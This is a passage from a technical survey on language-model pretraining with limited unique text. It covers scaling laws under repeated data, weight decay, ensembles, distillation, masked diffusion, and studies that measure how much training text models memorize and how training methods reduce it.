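To test the advice, Lovelace and colleagues trained the model that each loss law predicted would be best. In one comparison, every model had 500 million unique tokens and about 2 × 10^19 operations, so the number of parameters times the number of epochs had to be roughly 6.7 billion. The results are in perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

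| Law behind the choice | Parameters | Epochs | Unique tokens per parameter | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeats as fresh text | 700 million | 10 | 0.71 | 20.44 |
| Effective data, refitted to FineWeb | 950 million | 7 | 0.53 | 19.34 |
| Additive penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 0.23 | 17.73 |

The largest model performed best by a clear margin, and it also had the best average score on 19 language tasks. Rerunning two other configurations changed perplexity by no more than 0.04, so the largest model's lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

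With half as much compute, the models chosen under the same three laws had perplexities of 18.95, 18.65 and 18.48. Doubling the compute therefore raised perplexity under both older laws. The extra compute went into both larger models and more epochs, and the overfitting outweighed the benefit.

All three models are very large for their text. The compute-optimal size for 500 million tokens is about 25 million parameters, and by the earlier estimate, about 360 million parameters would be enough to store all the unpredictable information in those tokens. At this scale, the dispute is only about how far above 360 million parameters to go.

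### Why the earlier law favored small models

Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the constants in the earlier law. Muennighoff and colleagues took the basic Chinchilla constants from the experiments of Hoffmann and colleagues, then fitted only the parts about repetition and excess parameters to their own runs. Both groups used C4, but they tokenized and prepared the text differently and used different training code.

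The borrowed constants explained only 71 percent of the variation in loss among Muennighoff and colleagues' 29 single-epoch runs, which repeated no text. Constants fitted to those runs explained 99 percent. In the original analysis, the term for excess parameters had been compensating for the error in the borrowed constants.

Once Lovelace and colleagues corrected the constants, R_N* rose from 5.3 to 3,294, meaning that excess parameters lose almost none of their value. For 25 billion unique tokens, the corrected law gives a larger optimal model than the Chinchilla law does, whereas the original gave a smaller one. The reversal is convincing because the correction uses the earlier study's own data and form of the law.

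### When more compute raises the loss

The new advice also has a problem, because the additive law predicts that extra compute eventually raises the loss. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* calculates that, under this law, the best loss on 100 million unique tokens stops falling at around 10^18 operations. Past that point, adding either parameters or epochs increases the overfitting penalty by more than it lowers the rest of the loss. With a very large budget, the lowest loss under the law comes from training an enormous model for a single pass.

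A developer in that position would do better to leave some compute unused, which suggests a problem with the training method. The likely cause is weight decay, which Lovelace and colleagues held fixed within each series of runs. The table shows their results on 250 million unique tokens at two weight decay strengths, with the best model size and number of epochs for each according to the additive law.

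| Operations | Usual weight decay (0.1) | Perplexity | Strong weight decay (1.0) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^18 | 350 million parameters, 6 epochs | 23.38 | 350 million parameters, 6 epochs | 22.93 |
| 5 × 10^18 | 700 million parameters, 5 epochs | 22.91 | 550 million parameters, 6 epochs | 21.66 |
| 10^19 | 3 billion parameters, 2 epochs | 23.13 | 1 billion parameters, 6 epochs | 20.34 |

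Perplexity rose at the largest budget with the usual weight decay but kept falling with strong weight decay. The number of epochs stayed at six, so nearly all the extra compute went into parameters. The same thing happened on 500 million unique tokens, where the favored model grew from 830 million to 2.5 billion parameters when the budget tripled, with four epochs at each budget.

The advice to use very few epochs therefore depended on weak weight decay, but the advice to add parameters did not.

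### What strong weight decay does

At each update, weight decay shrinks the parameters by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay setting. In the experiments of Lovelace and colleagues, the highest learning rate was 0.0002 and each update processed about 65,000 tokens. At that rate and a weight decay setting of 0.1, a parameter that received no other updates would lose half its value after about 2.3 billion tokens, or four and a half passes over 500 million tokens. At a setting of 1.0, it would lose half its value in less than half a pass.

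Strong weight decay may help with repeated text because almost every batch reinforces general patterns, while a detail that appears in only one passage is reinforced once per epoch. Much of what the model learned about that detail can decay before the passage returns. This explanation is rough, because many patterns share the same parameters and the learning rate falls during training.

Raising the setting from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P, the overfitting coefficient in the simplest additive law, by about 70 percent, from 0.023 to 0.007. At 3.0, P was 29 times smaller than at 0.1. Switching from FineWeb to the more heavily filtered FineWeb-Edu changed P by only 5 percent.

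Strong weight decay raises the loss when the text is fresh. The fitted constant E rose from 1.84 to 2.05 with weight decay at 1.0, and to 2.79 at 3.0. In theory E measures only how unpredictable the text is, but since it changed with weight decay, it must also include some limits of the training method. The best weight decay depends on both compute and the amount of unique text. With 100 million unique tokens, 1.0 became the best of the four tested settings at about 10^18 operations, and with 400 million it became the best at 13 times as much compute.

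A developer can't afford to test many settings on a huge model. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* therefore fits a rule to small runs:

best weight decay ∝ N^0.40 × epochs^0.66 / U^0.87

Doubling the model raises the best setting by about 32 percent, doubling the epochs raises it by 58 percent, and halving the unique text raises it by 83 percent. The researchers tested this rule on a run with 16 times as much compute as any used to fit it, and the predicted settings were close to the best ones. But when they used the rule to train single models with even larger budgets, the loss eventually rose again. They suggest that they extrapolated the rule too far.

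### Tuning each model separately

Kim and colleagues tried to train the best possible model on 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. When they kept weight decay at the usual 0.1 and tuned the learning rate and number of epochs for each model size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters still did worse than one with 600 million.

They then tuned weight decay as well. For each size, they changed one setting at a time until no single change helped.

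| Parameters | Unique tokens per parameter | Best weight decay | Best number of epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 1.33 | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 0.67 | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 0.33 | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.14 | 3.2 | 8 |

The best weight decay for the two largest models was about 30 times the usual value. With these settings, the loss fell steadily with model size, even at 140 times the compute-optimal number of parameters. With N in billions, it closely followed

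L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

The smallest model in the table is already at about the storage threshold. According to the formula, increasing the size to 1.4 billion parameters lowers the loss by about 0.3, a large improvement. A developer with enough compute therefore has a good reason to train a model that could store all its training text several times over.

But the benefit soon runs out. Even an infinitely large model would have a loss only about 0.04 lower than the 1.4-billion-parameter one. Doubling the unique text would lower the infinitely large model's loss by about 0.2, according to the trend that Kim and colleagues fitted across 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens. Experiments by Xu and colleagues that start from 100 million tokens give similar estimates. Going from 1.4 billion parameters to infinitely many would lower the loss by about 0.04, and doubling the text would lower the infinitely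 large model's loss by about 0.25.

Reaching the storage threshold with the whole web would take far more compute than developers use now. For the estimated 100 trillion unique tokens, a model at the threshold would have about 71 trillion parameters, and training it for eight epochs would take about 3.4 × 10^29 operations. Anthropic reports, in the post by Kaplan, that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26. If training compute grew fourfold a year, closing that gap would take about six years. The model would also be extremely expensive to run. A model trained only on the estimated 1.3 trillion usable tokens of Chinese would need 6 × 10^25 operations, so a developer limited to Chinese text could reach the threshold today.

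### The boundary between compute-bound and data-bound training

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) describes three limits on training a model of a given size. Training is compute-bound if more passes over the same text would still lower the loss, data-bound if only new text would lower it, and model-bound if even unlimited new text would not. These categories take the number of parameters as fixed, so a data-bound developer can still lower the loss by training a larger model.

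To locate the boundary, they let R*, the constant that sets the ceiling in the effective-data formula, vary with the model and its text:

R* = K × (U/N)^−0.42 × N^−0.41

This law was fitted to models with 14 million to 600 million parameters. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, R* is about 14 for a model with 30 million parameters and 4 for one with 600 million. Extrapolating from these results, the paper concludes that the common advice to train for four epochs suits models of around 3 billion parameters at that ratio, and that larger models should train for fewer.

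At a fixed ratio of text to parameters, larger models appear to tolerate less repetition, but they also have more text. When U is fixed, the two powers of N almost cancel, and R* depends on N only to the power 0.01. Taken literally, the law implies that enlarging a model on the same text doesn't reduce the number of useful passes. That would make parameters an even better use of extra compute, but the exponents are uncertain enough to allow a substantial effect in either direction.

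The law also conflicts with findings by Yan and colleagues and by Chai and Xiong that more text allows more repetition. Under the law, ten times as much text supports fewer than half as many useful repetitions. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that any error in their single-epoch fit distorts the estimated value of repeated tokens. When they fitted the law to their two smallest model sizes and used it to predict the loss of the larger ones, the typical error was about 8 percent, or more than 0.2 on a loss of 3. Many of the differences that matter here are smaller than that. Like other effective-data laws, this one can't describe a loss that rises with more epochs.

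### Averaging several models

Compute can also go into an ensemble, a group of models trained separately on the same text. Each member starts from different random parameters and trains on the text in a different order. The ensemble predicts the next token by averaging its members' scores for each possible token. This averaging partly cancels errors specific to one training run and keeps the patterns that every member learned.

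Kim and colleagues found that an ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models reached a loss below 3.43, the limit for a single model of any size. They estimate that adding more members would lower the loss to a limit of 3.34. Choosing settings for the ensemble instead of for a single model lowered this limit to 3.27. With these settings, each member trained for twice as many epochs with half the weight decay, so it overfitted more than the best single model.

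Kim and colleagues cite a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li that may explain the advantage of ensembles. If several different features of the data can each support a prediction, a single model tends to learn only one, while separately trained models happen to learn different ones. Training the ensemble's members together loses most of the benefit. In an early experiment, ten models trained jointly beat a single model by only 0.02. Mixture-of-experts models also train all their parts together, so Kim and colleagues doubt that these models get the same benefit.

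Combining ensembles with larger members gives an estimated loss limit of 3.17, assuming infinitely many members, each infinitely large. The usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much unique text to match that loss. The best ensemble the researchers trained, with five members of 1.4 billion parameters each, reduced the unique text needed by a factor of 3.75. A single 1.4-billion-parameter model with tuned weight decay already reduced it by a factor of 2.09.

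Ensembles can also help when continuing to train an existing model. Kim and colleagues continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 percent for one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens with the original settings.

*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* examines when adding a model to an ensemble is a better use of compute than training a larger model or training for more epochs. In its fitted scaling law for 100 million unique tokens, the best model size and number of epochs rise at first as compute grows, then level off, after which most extra compute goes into more ensemble members. With 10^20 operations, this approach reached a loss below 3.20, while the older recipe never got below 3.35.

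A second member becomes worthwhile when compute exceeds roughly

14,000 × U^1.9

For 100 million tokens, this is about 2 × 10^19 operations, or roughly 7,000 times the compute-optimal budget for a single pass. For 100 trillion tokens, it would be about 6 × 10^30. The second figure is extrapolated across a millionfold increase in text, so it isn't a forecast, but it suggests that developers would enlarge a single model long before they trained several on the whole web.

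An ensemble lowers the number of unique tokens per parameter. Five 1.4-billion-parameter models have 7 billion parameters in total, or 0.03 unique tokens per parameter. But no model can use another's capacity, and all five may store much of the same information.

### Moving the gain into a small model

Running an ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute as running one member. Distillation avoids this by training a new model, the student, to imitate the larger system. Kim and colleagues generated text with eight 300-million-parameter models, then trained one new model of the same size on nine parts generated text to one part real text.

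The ensemble had a loss of 3.32 and the student 3.36, while the best 300-million-parameter model trained on the real text had 3.57. The student kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement with an eighth of its parameters. The best weight decay for the student was only 0.1, so training on a large amount of generated text seems to have removed most of the need for strong weight decay.

Distillation even worked with a single teacher the same size as the student. The teacher's loss was 3.71. The student's loss was 3.44 when its training mixture included the real text and 4.07 when it didn't.

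These results suggest that a finished model can have fewer parameters than were used in training. A developer short of text could train a huge model or a large ensemble, then distill it into a small student model for release. The student would have less room to store its training text, though it might still learn some narrow rules from its teachers.

### Hiding part of the text

Another way to get more from repeated text is to change the prediction task on each pass. Training a masked diffusion model does this by hiding a random share of the tokens in each passage and having the model predict them from the remaining tokens on both sides. To write new text, the model starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps.

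For *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues trained 100 masked diffusion models and 100 ordinary next-token models on 25 to 100 million unique tokens, for up to 800 epochs. On 100 million tokens, the best next-token model was trained for 50 epochs and the best diffusion model for 500. For diffusion models, repeated text was almost as good as fresh text for up to 100 epochs. Their fitted R* was about 500, compared with about 15 for next-token models.

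Diffusion models learn slowly, however. Earlier studies of single-epoch training found that a diffusion model could need up to 16 times as much compute to match a next-token model. Diffusion models perform better only when text is scarce and compute is plentiful.

A passage of 2,048 tokens can have 2^2048 different sets of hidden tokens, so the model almost never gets the same exercise twice. Unlike ordinary repetition, masking adds new cases, so in the earlier comparison between a procedure and a table, a table with a separate entry for every exercise would keep growing. Masking doesn't fully prevent memorization, because a model that had stored the whole passage could recognize it from the visible tokens and fill in the rest.

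Weak regularization of the next-token models explains much of the diffusion advantage. Prabhudesai and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1 for both kinds of model. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 257 million parameters and 100 million unique tokens:

| Training method | Loss with weight decay of 0.1 | Loss with strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 3.88 | 3.42 |
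| Masked diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

The diffusion figures are upper bounds on the true loss, so the small difference in the last column doesn't show which method is better.

Xu and colleagues then added masking to ordinary next-token training. Their model processes each passage twice, once intact and once with random tokens hidden, and training minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses. When combined with strong weight decay, masking lowered the held-out loss by a further 0.006 for a model with 72 million parameters and 0.03 for one with 1.4 billion. They estimate that the method helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text.

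The 1.4-billion-parameter model with masking also scored 10 percentage points higher on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions. But the model without masking scored 45 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so the gain is weak evidence of better reasoning.

Masking could shift the best use of compute toward either more epochs or more parameters. Diffusion models benefit from many more epochs, which leaves less reason to add parameters. In next-token training, the benefit of masking grew with model size, which slightly strengthens the case for larger models.

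### Can regularization replace a shortage of parameters?

Weight decay, dropout and masking are forms of regularization, which makes it harder for a model to fit the peculiarities of its training text. A shortage of parameters used to have a similar effect. Lovelace and colleagues write that their single-epoch results are consistent with strong weight decay reducing a model's effective capacity without changing its parameter count.

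Xu and colleagues use a simplified theory to make a related case for masking. In the theory, each passage contains some details that identify it and others that help predict text in general. With enough capacity and repetition, ordinary training can reach a low loss by relying almost entirely on the identifying details. Masking often hides those details, which pushes the model toward the general ones. The theory also predicts that masking helps more as capacity grows, which matches the experiments.

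Weight decay only adds a penalty for storing a large table of answers, though, whereas a model with too few parameters can't store one. As in the earlier example with 100,000 cases, enough repetition can outweigh the penalty.

Weight decay also seems to weaken mainly rare details. At the strong setting in the earlier calculation, a parameter with no other updates loses half its value after about 230 million tokens. A narrow rule that comes up once every million tokens would lose only about 0.3 percent between uses. A lookup policy made of many common narrow rules might therefore persist under strong weight decay, even if most details of individual passages faded.

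Developers also choose the strength of regularization by held-out loss, so this tuning doesn't remove narrow rules if they predict held-out text well. And strong weight decay gave no benefit when Kim and colleagues continued training the Llama model on mathematics, the kind of curated text that developers repeat most.

These studies evaluate models by held-out loss and benchmark scores, which don't show how much training text a model has stored. A lower held-out loss could mean that the model stores less and relies more on general procedures, or that it stores nearly as much but gives less weight to details that mislead it on new text. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could train the same large model on the same repeated text at several weight decay settings, then measure how many bits it stores and how well it performs on problems unlike those in training.

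## Does repeated text make models memorize more?

Repeating a passage makes a model more likely to memorize it, and larger models need fewer repeats. In controlled experiments, models rarely reproduce long stretches of a passage word for word after fewer than eight exposures, but after 128 exposures a model with 8 billion parameters can reproduce thousands of tokens. Even models far too small to store their whole training set memorize repeated passages.

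### Separating memorization from general knowledge

A model can complete a passage correctly without having stored it. Morris and colleagues give the example of asking a model for the value of 2^100. A model that can multiply will find the 31-digit answer even if the answer was not in its training text.

They therefore compare the trained model with a reference model, which represents general knowledge of the same kind of text. With a model's help, writing down a passage x takes −log₂ p(x) bits, where p(x) is the probability the model gives it. The number of bits the trained model has memorized about the passage is then

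log₂( max(p(x), p_ref(x)) / p_ref(x) )

If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 150, the trained model has memorized 50 bits of it. If the trained model needs 210, the measured memorization is zero.

Models can't use general knowledge to predict random strings, so Morris and colleagues used such strings to measure how much models can memorize. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, which makes 704 bits. They trained transformers with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on more and more strings until the total number of memorized bits stopped rising. The average limit was 3.5 bits per parameter with 16-bit numbers and 3.8 with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision added little capacity. The true capacity could be higher, because training may not find the best way to store the strings.

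A repeat of the experiment used 64-token passages of web text with all duplicates removed. As the dataset outgrew the model's capacity, the model memorized less of each passage and its loss on new text began to fall. Models trained on the largest datasets completed passages from their training text barely more often than passages they had never seen.

A model memorizes less of each passage as the number of passages grows because its total capacity is fixed. At a loss of 2 nats per token (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of information, equal to 1.44 bits), a 64-token passage contains about 185 unpredictable bits. A model with 1 billion parameters can store 3.6 billion bits, enough to hold 10 million such passages in full. With 100 million passages, it can store at most 36 bits of each on average, though it could still store some completely.

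Morris and colleagues used the loss of a model with 1.5 billion parameters to guess whether a passage had been in its training set. The accuracy score was 0.96 with 19 million training passages, 0.71 with 77 million and 0.55 with 171 million, where 0.5 is no better than chance. If each passage had 64 tokens, the datasets had about 0.8, 3 and 7 tokens per parameter. The average passage would then have become hard to recognize at ratios far below those of most released models.

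### Other estimates of capacity

The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter depends on the training method and on what the model has to store. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li in which models learned made-up biographies. Those models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, but 1 bit after 100.

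*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found that small transformers trained on random labels stored about 0.8 bits per parameter. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) found 0.5 to 1 bits per parameter for sequences of 100 bits each. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studied adapters, small sets of extra parameters that developers add to a finished model, and found that an adapter on a model with 1.5 billion parameters stored at least 2 bits per adapter parameter.

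The last column below gives the storage threshold that each figure implies, again with 2 nats of unpredictable information per token.

| Source | What the model stored | Bits per parameter | Unique tokens per parameter at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 3.5–3.8 | 1.2–1.3 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | Made-up biographies | 2 | 0.7 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | Made-up biographies | 1 | 0.35 |
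| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random strings | At least 2 | 0.7 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* | 100-bit sequences | 0.5–1 | 0.2–0.35 |

Some of these differences come from the length of training. In the adapter study, several models stored no measurable amount of the largest dataset. They had learned the overall statistics of random tokens, but 16,000 training steps were too few to memorize any particular string.

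Basareh and colleagues question whether capacity grows in proportion to parameters at all. They trained one-layer transformers on up to 49,920 random facts, each linking a subject and a relation to an object. Each fact appeared up to 40,000 times, and they tuned the training settings carefully. The width a model needed to learn all N facts grew only with the logarithm of N, so the number of parameters outside its token table grew roughly as (log N)².

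This doesn't mean a small model could store the web. In their setup, the vocabulary grows with the number of facts, and training also adjusts the table that holds a vector for each token. A 16-bit parameter can hold at most 16 bits, so a model with very few parameters elsewhere must store most of the facts in that table. Still, their results are good evidence that short training and poor settings make capacity look smaller than it is.

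### Which models could store their training text

Kim and colleagues' largest model had 1.4 billion parameters, so at 3.6 bits per parameter it could store about 5 billion bits. Its training text had 200 million unique tokens. They estimated that a single model of any size could not reach a loss below 3.43 nats per token. At that rate, the text contains about 1 billion unpredictable bits, about a fifth of what the model could store.

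The earlier estimates used 1.82 nats per token, the loss of an ideal predictor. A model trained on little text has less general knowledge, so it has to store more information to memorize each token. At 3.43 nats per token, the storage threshold falls from about 1.4 unique tokens per parameter to about 0.7.

A model with a trillion parameters could store about 3.6 trillion bits. If it trains on 15 trillion unique tokens and can't predict 2 nats of each token from general knowledge, the text contains about 43 trillion unpredictable bits, and the model has room for only about 8 percent of them. It would reach the threshold, where the unpredictable bits just fill its capacity, at about 1.25 unique tokens per parameter, which is one-sixteenth of the compute-optimal ratio of 20.

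The conclusion about the large model holds for every capacity figure in the table, since a smaller capacity would only leave it further from the threshold. The conclusion about the small one is less certain. If capacity is below about 0.7 bits per parameter, the model of Kim and colleagues could not store all its text either. It also trained for only eight epochs, while most capacity estimates come from models that saw their data hundreds of times, so it probably left much of its capacity unused.

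Many experiments on scarce text are nevertheless on the opposite side of the threshold from large training runs. When Lovelace and colleagues compared loss laws at equal compute, their models had 0.23 to 0.71 unique tokens per parameter, so they could overfit by storing the entire dataset. Models in large training runs can't store all their data, but they can still memorize the text that repeats most often. Results from scarce-text experiments on how much repetition a model tolerates, or how much weight decay it needs, may therefore not carry over to large runs.

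Nobody has tested the 3.6-bit figure on large sparse models. Morris and colleagues measured capacity directly only in dense models with up to 20 million parameters. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion total parameters but only 32 billion active ones. Such a model could store 8 percent of the text in the example if capacity followed total parameters, but only 0.3 percent if it followed active parameters. Jha and colleagues found that damage from repetition grew with total parameters, which suggests that the share is closer to 8 percent.

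### How many exposures it takes

Researchers measure the effect of repetition by inserting passages into the training text a set number of times, then giving the trained model the start of a passage and checking how it continues. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens. Most of the text came from educational web pages, and 2 percent came from out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg. Each group of 500 book passages appeared a set number of times, between 1 and 128.

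The table gives the longest continuation each model reproduced without error from a 50-token prompt. The number in brackets is how many of the 500 passages reached that length.

| Exposures | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | None | None | 50 tokens (2) |
| 16 | 50 tokens (1) | 500 tokens (4) | 5,000 tokens (2) |
| 32 | 3,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (46) |
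| 64 | 5,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (131) |
| 128 | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (248) |

With fewer than eight exposures, no model reproduced even 50 tokens. After 128 exposures, the largest model reproduced almost half the passages in full, while the smallest reproduced 7,000 tokens of only one passage.

A larger model must retain more from each exposure, either because it learns faster or because it forgets less, since even the smallest model had enough capacity for the repeated text. The 500 passages that appeared 128 times contain about 4 million tokens, or 12 million bits of unpredictable information at 2 nats per token, which is about 0.3 percent of what the smallest model could store.

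*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* found that larger models memorize faster. It also found that a model memorizes a second dataset faster after memorizing a first, so the rate can change during training.

Von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, tested whether the prediction task affects memorization. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on about 103 billion tokens each. One learned ordinary next-token prediction, while the other was trained mostly on documents with a middle section moved to the end, so it learned to fill gaps from the text on both sides. The training data for both included the same 33,720 book excerpts, in 12 groups that appeared between 1 and 128 times.

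They took ten windows from each excerpt and counted a window as extractable if the model gave the next 32 tokens a combined probability of at least 0.1 percent. By this measure, 3,279 windows (1.0 percent) were extractable from the ordinary model and 2,230 (0.7 percent) from the gap-filling model. Windows at the start of an excerpt were much easier to extract than those at random positions.

Extraction from the ordinary model rose quickly with repetition and then leveled off. Extraction from the gap-filling model began slowly but rose roughly linearly, and at 128 exposures it was higher than from the ordinary model. The gap-filling model had to fill a different gap each time an excerpt appeared, which delayed exact recall but didn't prevent it. This is some evidence that masking and similar methods have limits when text repeats many times.

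These results make a few passes over the web look fairly safe for text that occurs only once in the training set, since four epochs expose the model to it only four times. But a passage with 32 copies on the web gets 128 exposures over the same four epochs unless the developer removes the copies, so the number of epochs alone doesn't show how much a model will memorize.

### Why most memorized passages need repetition

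A passage has to survive all the training that happens between its appearances. In *Don't Forget!*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied this in Pythia, a family of open models with public training data and many saved snapshots. They calculated how each part of an update changes the loss on a particular passage:

change in loss = −(sensitivity of the loss) × (size of the update) × cos(angle)

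The angle is between the update and the direction that lowers the passage's loss fastest. The update helps the model predict the passage if the cosine of this angle is positive, and makes the model forget the passage if it is negative.

The model learned better from the passages it memorized, as measured by each passage's cosine with its own updates. The cosine was 0.3 to 0.4 for memorized passages with more than five copies in the training set, about 0.25 for memorized passages with fewer copies, and 0.18 for passages the model didn't memorize.

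For most of training, updates from other text worked against memorization of the frequently copied passages, so the model had to see them repeatedly to retain them. The same updates barely affected the rare memorized passages, which explains how a model can sometimes memorize text it has seen only a few times. Eichin and colleagues examined only 32 passages of each kind per model and simulated the updates at saved snapshots, so the exact values are uncertain.

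These results support earlier work showing that larger models forget less, but contradict the finding that they memorize faster. Slower forgetting would be enough to explain why Xu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model reproduced so many more passages.

### Checking against unseen text

Some apparent memorization is only good prediction. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers need to also run memorization tests on similar text that the model has never seen. They gave the 32-billion-parameter open model OLMo 2 the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training text and 5,000 from articles dated 2024, after its December 2023 training cutoff.

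| Length of continuation | Reproduced from training text | Expected rate for unseen text | Unseen rate as a share of training rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

About a quarter of the apparent memorization at ten tokens could therefore have come from ordinary prediction. At 50 tokens, the only match from the supposedly unseen text turned out to have been in the training text.

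The comparison can also reveal memorization that never appears in a model's output. Cooper and colleagues calculated the exact probability that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave to every 50-token passage in several books. They counted a passage as memorized if its probability was higher than that of any passage in a newer book by the same author, excluding the newer book's quotations from older works.

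By this test the model had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 percent of *The Hunger Games* and almost none of the thriller *Killer Instinct*. The threshold for *The Da Vinci Code* was a probability of 10⁻²¹, or an average of 38 percent per token. A user would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to be 95 percent confident of producing a stretch of text with that probability. Within 100,000 attempts, a user could expect to extract only 12.3 percent of the book. Counts of exact reproductions, such as those of Xu and colleagues, can therefore miss most of what a model has memorized.

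Llama 3.1 also shows why we can't infer much about any one text from the storage threshold. The 70-billion-parameter model, trained on 15 trillion tokens, could store about 0.6 percent of the unpredictable information in its training set. But a 200,000-token novel contains only about 600,000 bits of unpredictable information, so the model has room for roughly 400,000 such novels.

Cooper and colleagues criticize Morris and colleagues for treating successful extraction as unreliable evidence of memorization. They object partly because supposedly unseen text can contain near-copies of training text. I think the two sets of findings are mostly compatible. Morris and colleagues removed duplicates and measured the average passage, whereas popular books probably appear many times in a web-scale training set, at least in excerpts.

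### A loss that skips some tokens

Developers can repeat text many times and still largely keep a model from reproducing it word for word. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024) tested a training loss that leaves out some tokens, including in an extreme case where a model trained on a few samples many times. *Apertus* (2025) describes two open models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, that trained on 15 trillion tokens with this "Goldfish loss".

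A fixed formula uses the 50 tokens before each token to determine whether that token counts toward the loss. When a passage repeats exactly, the formula skips the same tokens each time, so the model is never trained to predict them in that passage. Apertus skipped about 0.3 trillion tokens, or 2 percent of the total. At that rate, a 500-token continuation would contain about ten skipped tokens. If the model had an even chance of predicting each one correctly, it would get all ten right about once in a thousand tries, and one wrong token can change everything after it.

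The Apertus team inserted book passages up to 128 times, using the same method as Xu and colleagues. They measured recall with ROUGE-L, the share of the true continuation that also appears in the model's output in the same order, with gaps allowed. Unrelated passages score about 0.18. These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter model, with 500-token prompts and continuations:

| Exposures | ROUGE-L | Longest exact copy |
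|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.178 | 5 tokens |
| 1 | 0.184 | 5–6 tokens |
| 32 | 0.185 | 5–6 tokens |
| 128 | 0.188 | 6–7 tokens |

Recall stayed at the baseline even after 128 exposures. When the model always picked the most likely token, it often fell into repetitive loops, which could have hidden some memorization. But its scores were just as low when it sampled tokens according to their probabilities, which produced much more varied text.

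Skipping tokens may not fully explain the reduced memorization. The larger Apertus model's 128 exposures were spread over as much as 9 trillion tokens, compared with 83 billion in the experiments of Xu and colleagues. The model therefore saw roughly a hundred times as much other text between exposures, which gave it more opportunity to forget. Training a model of the same size on the same text with an ordinary loss would separate the two explanations.

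The method's failures suggest that skipping tokens matters. Of 10,672 test passages, 22 scored at least 0.7, and all 22 came from famous works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution. The web contains many copies of these works with small differences in line breaks or spacing. Changing one token changes which of the following tokens the formula skips, so a token skipped in one copy counts toward the loss in another. Together, the copies can teach the model the whole passage. Developers who use this loss still have to remove near-duplicates, which are harder to find than exact copies.

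### Exact recall, stored facts and lookup policies

Exact recall means reproducing a passage's wording, whereas a stored fact is information the model can use to answer a question worded differently. Evidence of either doesn't show that a model relies on a lookup policy to choose its outputs.

Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) created *FictionalQA* to study how models recall text separately from how they learn facts. They had GPT-4o invent events, write a fact sheet for each one, and turn each sheet into news articles, blog posts and other documents. They then continued training existing Llama and Gemma models, with fictional text making up 5 percent of each batch.

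Larger models fitted the fictional documents faster, and the strongest eventually reproduced the last 50 tokens of every document they had trained on. Training on the fact sheets brought the loss almost to zero but improved the models' answers to questions about the events the least, while training on varied documents led to better answers. The training set had only about 66 fact sheets, which therefore repeated much more often than the documents, so the experiment can't separate the effect of repetition from that of variety.

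Kirchenbauer and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on documents about some events but not others. They then tested it with multiple-choice questions about both groups of events.

| Questions about | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the training text | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 points |
| Events left out of training | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 points |

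At most about half a point of the improvement seems to come from learning the particular events. The rest probably comes from learning what answers in these documents tend to look like. This knowledge raised the score because some wrong options were easy to rule out from the question alone. A narrow rule about what answers look like could form part of a lookup policy, although the model hasn't stored the answer to any particular question.

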